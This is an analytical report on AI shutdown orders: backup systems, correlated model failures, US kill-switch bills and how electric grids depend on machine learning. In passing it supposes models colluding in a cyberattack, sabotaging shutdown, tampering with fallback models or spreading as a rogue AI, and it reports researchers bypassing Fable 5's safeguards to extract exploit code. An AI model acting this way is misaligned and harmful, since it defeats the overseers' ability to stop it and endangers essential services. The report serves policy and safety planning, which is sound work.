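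Under Barnett and colleagues' "Last-minute Wake-up" plan for a late emergency, authorities deal with the immediate danger and then set up worldwide monitoring of AI computing. The monitoring might keep chips off completely or allow only verified work. Either way, it needs inspectors, records and communications that keep working long after the power is cut. The British amendment would make data centres take protective measures and introduce incident monitoring before they resumed work, but it would also let operators challenge a shutdown in the High Court. Businesses might also become less willing to accept a shutdown the longer it lasts. In Mondaq's example, an accountancy firm whose AI agent registers new clients might tolerate losing it for a few days, but losing it for weeks or months could be disastrous.

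This reply holds if essential services cannot run acceptably without the AI for as long as the authorities need to find every copy and set up lasting controls. If the services can run that long, the loss remains a harm that a government can weigh. A trial would have to run for days or weeks to measure how long the services can last.

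## Two remedies: keep control paths free of AI, or fall back on weaker AI

People who think a country can prepare for its dependence on AI have two main proposals. The first is separation, or building AI-free paths for ordering a halt and living through it. The second is weaker-model fallback, or switching to less capable AI.

### Why a backup has to fail independently

The case for separation starts from the rule that a backup should not share a cause of failure with the main system. Suppose a utility's main control system fails on one day in 100, and so does its backup. If the failures are unrelated, both fail on the same day about once in 10,000 days. Now suppose that a tenth of the main system's failures come from something that also disables the backup, such as a flood in the server room they share. Both then fail on at least one day in 1,000, even though each system still fails on only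 one day in 100.

An order to shut down AI models will disable both a main system and its backup if each contains a model the order covers, however reliable the backup is. A narrow order might spare the backup, but nobody can know beforehand how broad the order will need to be. Only a backup that contains no trained model would survive every such order.

The danger that prompted the shutdown order may also affect the backup, if the backup has the same flaw as the system it replaces. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, borrow a distinction from ecology to make this point. Several components that can do the same job protect a system only if they respond differently to the same shock.

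Separation covers two tasks that take very different amounts of effort. Keeping the shutdown path free of AI means maintaining a fairly short list of telephones, paper codes, breakers, meters and people, and it removes the blocking dependences that come from AI. Keeping essential services able to run without AI reduces the costly dependences, but involves thousands of organisations. Both tasks require more than removing AI, because software without AI still stops if it runs in a data centre that closes.

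### The safe-fallback proposal

The best-known version of weaker-model fallback is called "safe fallback". Regulators would require AI providers to prepare and test a replacement in advance for each important use of a model. If a model begins to look dangerous, the provider switches it off and moves customers to a weaker, more trusted model or to a system with no AI. The provider restores the stronger model once engineers have found and fixed the fault.

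The argument for making a fallback compulsory is economic. AI companies and their customers keep most of the profit from running a model, while a catastrophe would hurt everyone, so a company left to decide for itself will probably wait too long to shut the model down. If the company has already paid for a fallback, a shutdown does less damage, so officials can justify ordering a shutdown on weaker evidence of danger.

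The proposal's example is a company that uses GPT-5 to watch for cyberattacks. OpenAI receives credible reports that copies of GPT-5 are colluding to launch a cyberattack. It notifies the customers who use the model for cyber defence and immediately sends their requests to GPT-4, adjusting the prompts to suit the older model. OpenAI also becomes quicker to flag attempts to get round the model's safeguards, and the customer company puts human security experts on call. Both planned and tested these steps beforehand.

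The proposal is explicitly tentative. It is based on about 15 hours' thought and suggests weaker AI only as a first answer to the question of what to fall back on. Its model names are also dated. GPT-5 did not exist when the proposal appeared, and by June 2026 Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) listed GPT-5.5 among models less capable than the company's own.

A limited form of fallback to weaker AI is already in commercial use. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), separate AI systems called classifiers check requests to Fable 5. If a request appears to concern cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model's abilities, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers it instead. This happens in fewer than 5 percent of sessions. The classifiers are themselves trained models, so an order to shut down all AI would remove them too. A provider that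 withdraws a whole model does not need a classifier, because it can redirect every request.

The US export-control order of June 2026 gives some idea of how long a withdrawal takes. Anthropic received the order at 5:21 pm Eastern time, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), and kept all its other models running. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) ran a script that sent Fable 5 a short message about once a minute. It stopped getting answers at 9:59 pm, more than four and a half hours after the order arrived. That is one customer's experience, and the delay includes whatever time the company spent reading the order and deciding how to comply. The script then received an error message advising the user to switch to Opus 4.8. A person can switch in seconds, but a program stops working unless someone has prepared it for the change.

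### A water utility under each remedy

An invented water utility shows how the remedies differ. Its town uses 500 cubic metres of water an hour and has a hilltop tank that holds 5,000, so a full tank can supply the town for ten hours if pumping stops. Conventional controllers start the pumps when the tank runs low and add chlorine in proportion to the flow. A small forecasting model on the utility's own server moves pumping to the hours when electricity is cheap. A frontier model rented from a provider ranks alarms, sorts customers' calls and suggests which valves to close when a main bursts.

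Under separation, the utility can lose both models and still supply water. The controllers follow fixed tank levels, technicians check the chlorine by hand, and dispatchers send out repair crews by radio. Electricity costs more, and the utility finds some leaks only when a customer calls. If the controllers were already running the pumps, no switchover is needed there. Staff might need several hours to take over the alarms and dispatching, but the tank holds ten hours of water. The plan could fail if the forecasting model has been adjusting the controllers for years and nobody knows a safe fixed setting any more, or if the only person who knew the valves has retired.

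Under weaker-model fallback, the provider switches the utility to an older model, and the small forecaster keeps running because the order does not cover it. The utility still gets help with alarms and calls, but the advice is worse, probably especially in unusual situations such as two bursts at once. The switch takes seconds if the utility has tested it, and perhaps hours if its software returns an error instead. The older model may misread alarms that nobody has tested it on. It may also be overloaded because all the provider's other customers are switching at the same time, so the provider has to keep spare chips ready.

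If the order covers all the provider's models, this second plan doesn't help the utility, and its staff have to use the radios and fixed tank levels anyway. They may be badly out of practice by then. If a weaker model handles every small incident well, staff never have to work without AI, so relying on that model can make the AI-free remedy less effective.

### What a weaker model shares with the suspect one

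The Fable 5 case shows how a fallback can have the same problem as the model it replaces. The government acted after Amazon researchers bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, produce code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then found that Opus 4.8, the model it had told customers to use instead, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could reproduce the exploit, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic took this as evidence that the behaviour was routine and the danger slight, though it had an interest in reaching that conclusion. If the behaviour had been dangerous, moving customers to Opus 4.8 would not have removed the danger.

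Research suggests that different language models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, against 33 percent for random guessing. In another set of 349 models, the rate was 42 percent, against 13 percent for random guessing. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

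These two effects work in opposite directions when the fallback is an older model from the same provider. Shared methods should make its mistakes more like the stronger model's, but its lower accuracy should make them less alike. The data do not show which effect is larger. In the set of 71 models, agreement was about 2 percentage points higher when two models came from the same company, and about 5 points higher for each standard deviation increase in one model's accuracy. In the larger set, the differences were about 7 points for a shared company and only 1 point for accuracy.

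Switching to another company's model does not solve the problem either. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found that their errors had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, possibly because their training data overlap. Tieman and Markou compressed the outputs of 38 models together to estimate how differently the models produce text, then checked how often pairs failed in the same way on other tests. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, shared failure averaged 0.167 among the most similar pairs and 0.086 among the most different. A provider could use this measure to pick a fallback, but even the most different pairs failed together more often than chance on average.

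Jo (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, objects that findings like these depend heavily on the baseline. Two models may agree more than expected because some questions are hard for both. This objection matters for explaining the agreement but less for judging a backup, because if an unusual emergency is too hard for both models, both fail. A more serious limitation is that all this research measures wrong answers to test questions, not whether an older model would join in a plot, which officials in the safe-fallback example would need to know.

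Models can also depend on the same infrastructure. ITPro's *What does disaster recovery look like in an AI-centric world?* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had overlapping outages of two to three hours in early September 2026. Whatever the cause, a customer planning to switch from one to another might have found both unavailable. Todd Thiemann, an analyst at Omdia, told ITPro that recovering an AI agent may also require its access keys and the service that checks identities. A fallback that uses the same login as the suspect model can therefore fail along with it.

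A hostile model with access to the provider's computers might have tampered with the fallback model. Storing a copy offline before the suspect model existed would guard against this, but if the last model that people fully trust is several generations behind, it may be too weak to do the work.

### Real and documented fallback

AI-free paths avoid these shared flaws, but they cost money and decay. The utility has to keep radios, spare controllers and software licences that it hardly uses, and pay staff to practise slower methods. It could limit the cost by applying Thiemann's idea of a "minimum viable company", the assets and services a firm must restore to keep operating. The utility needs an AI-free way to pump and disinfect water, but not to send marketing emails. The cost may also be fairly low now, since Johnny Yu of the research firm IDC told ITPro that AI usually speeds up an application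 rather than forming a core part of it.

Decay is harder to see because the written plan stays the same. A 2026 essay on human fallback, mainly about chemical plants, distinguishes real fallback from fallback that is only a sentence in a risk register promising to "switch to manual". In real fallback, staff know what triggers the switch and who may order it, they have drilled the procedure, and managers have watched them keep the plant within its safety limits without AI. The essay's test is whether the institution could run for 72 hours without AI, under stress, if it had to start this week.

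The Mail & Guardian's *The Best AI System Is Not the One That Never Fails* (2026) similarly distinguishes human override (the power to switch the AI off) from operational fallback (the ability to carry on afterwards). It recommends that control rooms sometimes run with part of their AI unavailable, to learn which decisions slow down and which operations have to stop. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) warns that without such practice, people who supervise AI gradually lose their own skill at the work. Even AWS, which sells AI services, tells customers in *AGENTOPS07-BP04 Implement break-glass operational runbooks* to rehearse manual procedures and keep emergency contact details current before an agent fails.

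The human-fallback essay also proposes that plants set a target for how quickly staff must stabilise the process by hand, for example 30 minutes, and measure how long it actually takes. In the essay's fictional exercise, staff at a distillation column expect to need 15 to 30 minutes and discover that it could take much longer. One junior operator realises that their only experience of running the column without the AI comes from training slides. Because the exercise is invented, it shows what a drill might reveal, not how real plants perform. The essay proposes bringing the AI back in stages, at first only to give advice while people keep control and compare its suggestions with their own decisions.

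Seventy-two hours is a sensible first target because it spans several shifts, but some halts last longer. Customers lost Fable 5 for 19 days in a dispute where the company cooperated and no AI had escaped. A utility that passes when tested alone may also have relied on borrowed contractors and spare parts, which would run out if every utility in the region needed them at once.

### Where the views part

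People who seem to disagree about circular dependence are often imagining different shutdown orders. If officials withdraw one model, a weaker one can take over much of its work, and Yu's description suggests that most businesses would manage. If officials close whole data centres, the weaker model stops working too, along with a good deal of conventional software. Anyone who expects an AI system to escape will plan for data centre closures.

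They also disagree about whether the loss of services would be bearable, which probably depends on the service and the length of the halt. For example, a town can manage for a month without cheap pumping, but not without chlorine.

Both remedies assume that organisations know where they use AI. The invented utility can list its two models, but a real utility may have bought a pump controller without knowing that the manufacturer had put an AI model in it. Such gaps are a bigger problem for separation, because one overlooked model can cause a control path to fail in a shutdown when everyone believed the path was free of AI.

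The last disagreement is about feasibility. Supporters of separation have to show that organisations will keep paying for equipment and skills they rarely use, while supporters of falling back on weaker models have to show that a model can be trustworthy and still good enough for the job. A drill can test the first claim, but the second is harder to test because a model that behaves well in a drill may not do so in an emergency.

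## Which AI systems a shutdown order would cover

Whether an essential service needs a fallback depends first on which AI systems the shutdown covers. The bills American lawmakers proposed in 2026 mostly concern individual companies' models, while people who fear an escaped AI have in mind a much broader shutdown that closes data centres.

### From one model to the whole internet

The table compares four scopes. No government seems to have ordered an AI shutdown wider than a few of one company's models, so the entries on services are inferences from how organisations use AI and rented computing.

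| Scope | What stops running | Effect on essential services | Closest legal text or plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model | The model and every product that calls it | Probably no service stops outright. Utilities, hospitals and banks lose help with tasks such as sorting fault reports until they switch to another model. | AI Kill Switch Act |
| All frontier models of one or more providers | The models, their products and any fallback model that the order also covers | Dispatching, customer service and cyber defence slow down at many organisations at once. If the order covers every leading provider, they have no comparable model to switch to. | California's SB 1047, for one developer |
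| AI data centres | Every model in the buildings, plus conventional software that customers keep there | Services stop or slow down if their ordering, records, forecasts or messages run in those buildings. Pumps and breakers with local controls keep working. | The British amendment on data-centre shutdown equipment |
| Whole clouds or the internet | Most remotely hosted software and the links between sites | Card payments, electronic prescriptions and the ordering of fuel and food largely stop. Equipment with local controls runs until it needs supplies or a distant operator. | Vermeer's study of last resorts |

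Disruption increases most when a shutdown order extends from frontier models to data centres, because an organisation then also loses its conventional software unless it has a copy running elsewhere.

An order's scope also depends on which activity it stops. Developers train a model once, over weeks or months, and then run it to answer requests, a step called inference. Because essential services use inference, an order that stopped only training would hardly affect them, but it would also do nothing about a dangerous model already in use.

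### The AI Kill Switch Act

The most detailed of the American bills is the House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917, which Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced on 23 July. It would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to restrict an AI system or shut it down. A "covered technology" is an AI system whose development took computing power worth more than $100 million at the going US price for cloud computing. A "covered entity" must operate such a system, or a product that incorporates one, and offer the technology to others through a hosted service or something similar. Together with its affiliates, it must also have earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year.

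The bill does not exempt narrow AI as such, but its $100 million threshold has much the same effect. A demand forecaster small enough to run on a utility's own server would fall far below it. A hospital that uses a frontier model only for its own staff also falls outside the bill, because it does not offer the model to anyone else. It is therefore not subject to the bill's duties or fines, which run to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order, but it still loses the model when the Secretary orders the provider to shut it down.

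The thresholds could also miss dangerous systems. Read literally, the revenue test would exclude a model released in March until the following January, because it earned nothing the year before. A court might instead count the combined revenue of all a company's large models, and the Secretary must update both definitions every year, so officials could probably close this gap. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) questions whether the bill would cover even the Hugging Face breach that prompted it. That breach began in an internal test of a model OpenAI had not released, and a covered incident has to happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing" (red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its flaws). An agent that breaks into another company has arguably left the test, but the bill focuses on technology offered to others,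 so it may still exclude an unreleased model.

Before issuing an emergency order, the Secretary must determine that a covered incident has occurred. Unintended conduct that kills ten people or does $100 million in economic damage would qualify, and so would sabotage of a shutdown instruction. The definition also includes a system that pursues a goal nobody intended, for example by disobeying its operator in a setting related to critical infrastructure. A frontier model that ignored an instruction in a grid control room might justify an order before it had hurt anyone. A low threshold is sensible in such settings, but it makes an order easiest to justify where a shutdown may do the most damage.

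An order goes to "the covered entity at issue", which suggests that the Secretary would have to find an incident at each company before halting it. Stopping even one model may take more than one order. If a cloud company runs a licensed copy on its own machines, stopping the developer's copy leaves the licensed one running. Stopping the licensed copy would take a separate order, which the Secretary could issue only if the cloud company meets the revenue test. A small firm running a downloaded model would not meet the test, so the Secretary could not order it to stop.

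### Who weighs the damage

The bill does address the harm a shutdown can cause to people who rely on a model. When writing the rules on shutdown capability, due 90 days after enactment, the Secretary must consider requiring a graduated set of measures. One of them is "transitioning an operation dependent on such technology to a backup system" or to an earlier version of the technology, which corresponds to the weaker-model fallback. The Secretary must also consider the risk that a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure.

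Neither duty reappears in the section on emergency orders. That section requires action to be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident, which covers the danger from the AI but not the harm from losing it. The Secretary must consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, but need not consult the departments responsible for energy or health. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* describes a response in which officials might first limit access or reduce computing power, and shut the model down completely only if that failed. Officials could do this, and the proportionality requirement gives them a reason to, but the emergency section does not require them to move anyone to a backup first.

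A water utility that rents the model would learn of the order only after the company had received it. The company must then tell operators and users, "to the extent practicable", how the order might affect them. The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order stays in force in the meantime, and the request fails if the Secretary does not decide within five days. The company can also go to a federal appeals court. The bill gives the utility neither of these rights, and it sets no date on which an order expires.

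If the first set of rules made providers prepare and test a backup for customers in essential services, the gap in the emergency section would matter much less. But if the rules required only an off switch, a provider could comply fully and still leave the utility without a backup. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, expects companies to meet the government's minimum standard and stop there, which would create "a sort of false baseline of safety". Thierer opposes the mandate altogether and thinks officials are more likely to misuse the power than to stop a cyberattack with it, but his point about minimum standards could equally support a stricter rule that requires tested backups.

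The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), the vetoed SB 1047, would have given the decision to the developer. It would have covered models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations at a cost above $100 million. The cost was based on computing prices at the start of training, so a model would not have lost coverage later as computing became cheaper. The House bill does not specify which date's prices to use, so a model could lose coverage that way.

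Under SB 1047, a "full shutdown" meant that the developer stopped training the model, running it, and running all the derivatives under its control. Derivatives included exact copies, copies with limited further training, and copies combined with other software. A full shutdown would have stopped a triage tool the developer had built around a copy of the model, but not copies that other people had downloaded and ran themselves, because the developer no longer controlled those.

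The developer's duty to consider critical infrastructure applied at the moment of the shutdown, when the House bill has no explicit requirement of that kind. But developers often know little about what customers do with their models. It is also unclear what a developer could have done about any risk it found. If it had kept one copy running for a hospital, it would not have completed a full shutdown as defined by the bill that imposed the duty. That bill does mention the risk of shutting down "particular" derivatives, so perhaps the drafters expected developers to stop different copies at different times.

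SB 1047 would have required developers to publish a redacted safety protocol describing the conditions under which they would carry out a full shutdown. Customers such as utilities could have read those conditions beforehand and planned for them.

### Other bills, and where they stood in December 2026

Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would require anyone selling an advanced AI model in the United States to build in a kill switch. The company, not the government, would decide when to use it. On 16 September Kennedy asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, but his fellow Republican Rand Paul blocked it by objecting. According to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), Paul warned that such an open-ended mandate could cover search engines and medical applications, and asked whether doctors would have to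 build a kill switch into prescription analysis.

Paul was talking about the burden of regulation, but his example also raises the question of which systems a mandate would cover. Kennedy could limit the mandate to companies that sell frontier models, so the doctor would not have to build a shutdown switch. But if the doctor's prescription software calls one of those models, it stops working when the company shuts the model down. A narrow bill can therefore still disrupt many services, and an exemption for doctors would not prevent this.

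The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a company's AI development if the company's actions presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Using this power would cause little disruption to essential services if "development" means only training and research, but it could disrupt them as much as the AI Kill Switch Act if the term also covers running finished models.

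Senator Bernie Sanders proposes the broadest prohibition. His Artificial Superintelligence Ban Act, unveiled on 23 September, would permanently ban superintelligent AI. *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) reports that it would also create a Cabinet-level department to police the industry. The ban's effect on services depends on how superintelligence is defined. The summary that WLRN quotes includes systems that "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities", while the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders describes systems that surpass human intelligence. Some people would argue that the leading models of 2026 already match human performance on many tasks, so the first definition could ban models in current use. The second would more probably cover only future models.

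None of these bills appears to have become law by the beginning of December 2026. The AI Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast. Lieu wanted the House to pass it before the session ended on 3 January; otherwise it would have to wait for the next Congress. His position had improved, since House Democrats had elected him to their fourth-highest post and, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Democrats had won majorities in both chambers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* adds that it is still unclear what form the new Congress's work on AI will take. Kennedy faces a harder task. He told Fox News that his Republican colleagues had "no appetite" for doing anything (*Rand Paul clashes with fellow Republican over AI 'kill switch'*, 2026).

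### What a worldwide halt would leave running

Proposals for a worldwide halt may do less damage to essential services than these bills, although they sound much wider. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Barnett and colleagues work, published two of them in 2025. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* calls for an "off switch", the technical and legal ability to restrict dangerous AI everywhere, and then for an internationally coordinated halt to frontier AI activities. The institute's later draft of an international agreement would prohibit new training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations, a hundredth of SB 1047's threshold, but preserve access to current AI applications considered safe. An international body could also grant exemptions for activities such as self-driving vehicles and medical technology.

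*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* would halt frontier AI development, while the draft agreement sets its limits by the size of the training run and then exempts certain uses. The draft agreement's method is more helpful to a utility, because officials can identify exempt uses in advance. Both halts are mainly planned stops to further development, so a power company could keep its existing forecasting system. But in an emergency, if the danger comes from a model already in use, an exemption for existing applications would protect the model that the authorities need to stop.

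A list of permitted uses can't help once a rogue AI has spread around the world. Vermeer's RAND paper of November 2025 examines this case and considers shutting down the internet or using nuclear electromagnetic pulses. These would be the broadest and most destructive forms of shutdown, and neither can be limited to the rogue AI while sparing systems such as a pharmacy's ordering software.

An internet shutdown would isolate copies of the AI without necessarily stopping them. A copy on a computer with power could keep running until the connection returned, while hospitals and fuel companies would lose their links at once. AI-free paths offer little protection against an electromagnetic pulse, which would physically damage equipment. A pump controller with no trained model in it is still an electronic device, so a utility that had removed every model from its control path could lose the path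 anyway. Vermeer doubted that either option would work reliably, so a government that used one would almost certainly damage services and might still not stop the AI.

### Why the line between frontier and narrow AI blurs

All of these proposals assume that officials can separate frontier models from the narrow AI that services might safely keep. In practice the two overlap, probably most often when a narrow product calls a frontier model over the network. Paul's prescription software could be such a product. The doctor uses it only to check a new drug against the patient's other medicines. One version might use a small model on the clinic's own computer, while another might send each prescription to a frontier model with instructions to look for dangerous combinations. The two could look the same on screen, but only the second would fail when the provider shut down its model.

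The House bill addresses such products only through duties on their sellers. A software company that builds a frontier model into its product, makes the technology available to others and earns $500 million from it could become a covered entity. Most makers of specialised software are much smaller and would have no duties under the bill, including any duty to tell a clinic which model its software calls.

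Infostart's *Vészféket kaphat a mesterséges intelligencia* (2026), a Hungarian report on the bill, says Lieu wants to act now because AI has begun to carry out financial transactions, control transport networks and take part in cyber defence. These are good reasons to want a shutdown switch, but using it would also impair those services. A definition based on training cost cannot show whether a particular bank or railway relies on a frontier model to provide them.

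Shared hardware causes a different problem. The chips that run a frontier model can also run a grid operator's forecaster, and a cloud company may move both between machines during the day. If the company cooperates and its software can be trusted, the company can stop the frontier model's processes and leave the forecaster running. If officials suspect that the model has tampered with that software, they will want to cut power to the whole hall, which would also shut down the forecaster. Cloud companies also group their data centres into regions, where many buildings may depend on the same login or storage service. Closing the building that houses that service could stop customers' programs in buildings that stay open. An exemption for narrow AI would then have no practical effect unless the narrow AI ran on separate machines.

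Small models can also acquire abilities from large ones through distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate a large one's outputs at a fraction of the cost. The small model may run on an office server and fall far below any $100 million threshold. SB 1047's list of derivatives includes only copies of the original model, so it probably would not have covered a distilled one. The House bill counts the computing power used to develop a system, but it is unclear whether that includes the computing power used to develop the large model.

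A small distilled model is attractive for an essential service because it keeps working when the provider or the data centre closes. Whether the service should keep using it depends on why the authorities stopped the large model. A stolen password to the large model's servers doesn't affect the small one, but if the large model had given subtly bad advice, the small one may have learned to give the same advice.

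## Whether electric grids can run without machine learning

Telephones, fuel pumps and data centres all need electricity, so both essential services and the shutdown path depend on the grid. Its wires store almost no energy, so generation has to match consumption at every moment. The controls that act within seconds to prevent a blackout contain no trained model. Operators use machine learning mainly for the forecasts that help them plan hours and days ahead. A grid that lost those forecasts would probably keep running, but at a higher cost and with less margin for error.

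### How a grid stays in balance

When a power station fails, the grid first draws on inertia, which needs no control system. The generators in large power stations are heavy machines that spin in step with the alternating current, which in North America completes 60 cycles a second (60 hertz). If consumption exceeds generation, these machines supply the difference from their kinetic energy, so they slow down and the frequency of the current falls.

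The frequency initially falls at a rate of *f* × *P* / 2*E*, where *f* is the normal frequency, *P* is the missing power and *E* is the energy stored in the spinning machines. If a hypothetical 60-hertz grid with a demand of 60 gigawatts (GW) and 240 gigawatt-seconds of stored energy lost a 1.2 GW power station, the frequency would start to fall by 0.15 hertz a second. After four seconds with no other response, it would be down by about 0.6 hertz, enough on many grids for relays to start disconnecting customers.

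Governors normally stop the fall before that. A governor measures a turbine's speed and lets in more steam, gas or water when the speed drops. With a common setting, a fall of 0.06 hertz makes a generator raise its output by 2 percent of its capacity. If 60 GW of generators all had governors and spare capacity, they would replace the missing 1.2 GW. On real grids, fewer generators can respond, so the frequency falls further. Early governors used spinning weights and modern ones use electronics, but both follow a fixed rule.

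The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the continent's grid reliability standards, tracks how close grid frequency comes to the level at which relays cut off customers. In the 2024 disturbances that NERC's *State of Reliability* (2025) analysed, the smallest gap was 0.334 hertz on the western grid and 0.439 hertz on the eastern one.

Governors stop the frequency from falling but do not bring it back to 60 hertz. Automatic generation control restores it over the following minutes. A computer in the control centre compares the frequency and the power flowing to neighbouring grids with their scheduled values, combines the differences in a fixed formula, and every few seconds sends generators signals to raise or lower their output.

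About every five minutes, dispatch software calculates the cheapest way to meet demand without overloading any line. The day before, in a step called unit commitment, similar software selects which power stations to start, because starting some of them takes many hours. Both programs solve equations that engineers wrote, so they are conventional automation, but they need forecasts of demand, wind and sunshine that often come from trained models.

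| Level of control | Time scale | Method | What a halt of all trained models would remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inertia | Immediate | Physical | Nothing |
| Governors and protective relays | Under a second to about half a minute | Conventional automation | Nothing |
| Automatic generation control | Seconds to minutes | Conventional automation | Nothing |
| Dispatch | Minutes | Conventional automation, partly fed by machine learning | Some short-term forecasts |
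| Unit commitment and forecasting | Hours to days | Conventional automation fed by machine learning | The best forecasts of demand, wind and sun |

The last column assumes that the conventional software runs on the grid operator's own computers, not in a data centre that the order closes.

### What machine learning does in control rooms

The clearest inventory of how a grid operator uses machine learning comes from the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs the grid for more than 27 million people. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) separates current uses from potential ones and lists few current uses. One set of models forecasts how much charge the state's batteries will hold and how much power large flexible consumers will use. These forecasts are made for two hours, a day and a week ahead, and are updated every hour. The main forecast averages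 seven fairly simple kinds of model, such as decision trees, and a neural network provides an additional forecast for some extreme weather.

ERCOT is also developing a model to find errors in market prices. Its staff now use fixed rules for this, and some errors could go unnoticed for more than six months. This is bad for the market, but it shows that the grid can run for a long time without the model.

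The other uses of machine learning in ERCOT's review are possibilities. Machine learning might correct the inertia estimates that a physical model produces, find the source of oscillations, or speed up the calculations that check whether the grid could survive the loss of a line. Language models might recommend actions in an emergency, including which customers to disconnect. ERCOT calls its assessment of many of these uses preliminary and says that adoption has been slow, partly because engineers cannot see how a model reaches its answer. Much of ERCOT's data is incomplete or hard to access, and few of its staff have the training to build such models.

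Both current entries are tools ERCOT builds itself. A forecast that an operator buys from a supplier could contain a trained model without appearing on such a list, so the inventory probably understates dependence on machine learning somewhat.

Evidence from other operators points the same way, though it is older and vaguer. Marot, Bessa and colleagues, in *The impact of the growing use of machine learning/Artificial Intelligence*, report on work for CIGRE, an international association of grid engineers. They surveyed 109 participants in 26 countries in late 2022 and early 2023, of whom 58 were system operators. From this and other research they chose five applications for their maturity and the industry's interest in them:

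- forecasting renewable energy
- assessing whether the grid would stay stable after a fault
- managing alarms
- inspecting equipment from images
- relieving overloaded lines

They write that operators use or could use these applications, which leaves open how many control rooms had adopted any of them.

The mid-Atlantic grid operator PJM was cautious too. *Insights from PJM Interconnection's Exploration of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes enormous potential that "will not be fully realized overnight". Choi, Jain and colleagues (2024) write in *Generative AI for Power Grid Operations* that many utilities are reluctant to use machine learning because it takes expertise, labelled data, computing power and money. They expect generative AI to lower these barriers, since a utility could customise a model that someone else had trained. If they are right, a count of today's uses will soon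 be out of date.

Such counts also depend on what one calls AI. *Generative AI for Grid Operations*, a set of slides by Kroposki from December 2025, includes the expert systems of the 1980s, which followed if-then rules and are conventional automation in the sense used here. ERCOT includes linear regression, which fits a straight line to past data. Linear regression is a very simple trained model, so an order to stop every trained model would rule out forecasting methods that are decades old. None of the American bills would require this. Under such an order, an operator could still look up a past day with similar weather and adjust that day's demand figures by hand.

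### AI agents and the rule against cloud services

The most advanced proposals for control rooms come from the US National Laboratory of the Rockies, where Kroposki works. Its eGridGPT system combines a language model with a simulation of the grid to advise operators. A related tool uses AI agents to sort alarms, which can arrive at 1,000 an hour. In the example on Kroposki's slides, the tool detects falling frequency and missing measurements, suggests responses such as adjusting generation, and prompts the operator to answer yes or no.

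These are research projects. The *Knowledge Sharing Brief AI in Power Systems* (2024) from ISON, a network of system operators, still described AI support for operating decisions as a subject for scoping research. No operator seems to have reported by late 2026 that an AI agent controls its transmission equipment without human approval. This is only moderate evidence that none does, because utilities have security reasons not to describe their control rooms.

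Existing security rules limit how much a halt could disrupt these systems. Kroposki says that NERC's rules for protecting critical infrastructure currently allow no cloud services, so his laboratory designs its model to run on the utility's premises, even on a laptop. Such a model would keep working if the large data centres closed, but an order covering every trained model would still stop it. ERCOT describes the use of cloud services as limited rather than banned, and lists this restriction among the barriers to machine learning. It suggests that NERC may need to revise its definitions to accommodate cloud computing.

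A looser rule would make machine learning cheaper for utilities, but it would also make control rooms depend on buildings that a wide shutdown order would close. Kroposki's list of future control-room functions includes a hybrid of on-site and cloud computing, along with more automation "especially in emergency condition". Operators most need help during emergencies, when a halt is also most likely to take it away.

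Control-room operators may slow the adoption of machine learning. Cassiadoro, Kincic and colleagues (2021), in *High Value Opportunities to Advance Automation in Electric Grid Control Rooms*, describe operators as traditionally hesitant about new tools. One of the operators' conditions for accepting a tool is that people can take manual control if it malfunctions. Meeting that condition when the tool is installed does not prevent the later loss of skill that Bainbridge described.

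### Losing the forecasts

As an illustration with invented figures, suppose a 60 GW grid forecasts the next day's demand with an average error of 2 percent, or 1.2 GW, and that without machine learning the error rises to 3 percent, or 1.8 GW. The operator would then have another 0.6 GW of uncertainty to cover with reserves, which are mostly generators standing ready to produce more.

The operator would want more than 0.6 GW, since reserves have to cover bad days as well as average ones. If the errors follow a bell curve and the operator wants enough reserve on 99 days out of 100, losing machine learning raises the requirement from about 3.5 GW to about 5.2 GW. At $10 an hour for each megawatt held ready, the extra 1.7 GW costs roughly $400,000 a day. That is less than 1 percent of the grid's electricity bill, which is about $58 million a day at $40 a megawatt-hour. On these assumptions, the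 grid's dependence on machine learning is mild.

Measured figures would be better, but no grid operator seems to have published a comparison of its forecasts with and without machine learning over the same period. An operator could produce one without risk to customers by running a simple forecast alongside the usual one for a year and recording how much worse the simple one was, particularly during storms and heatwaves.

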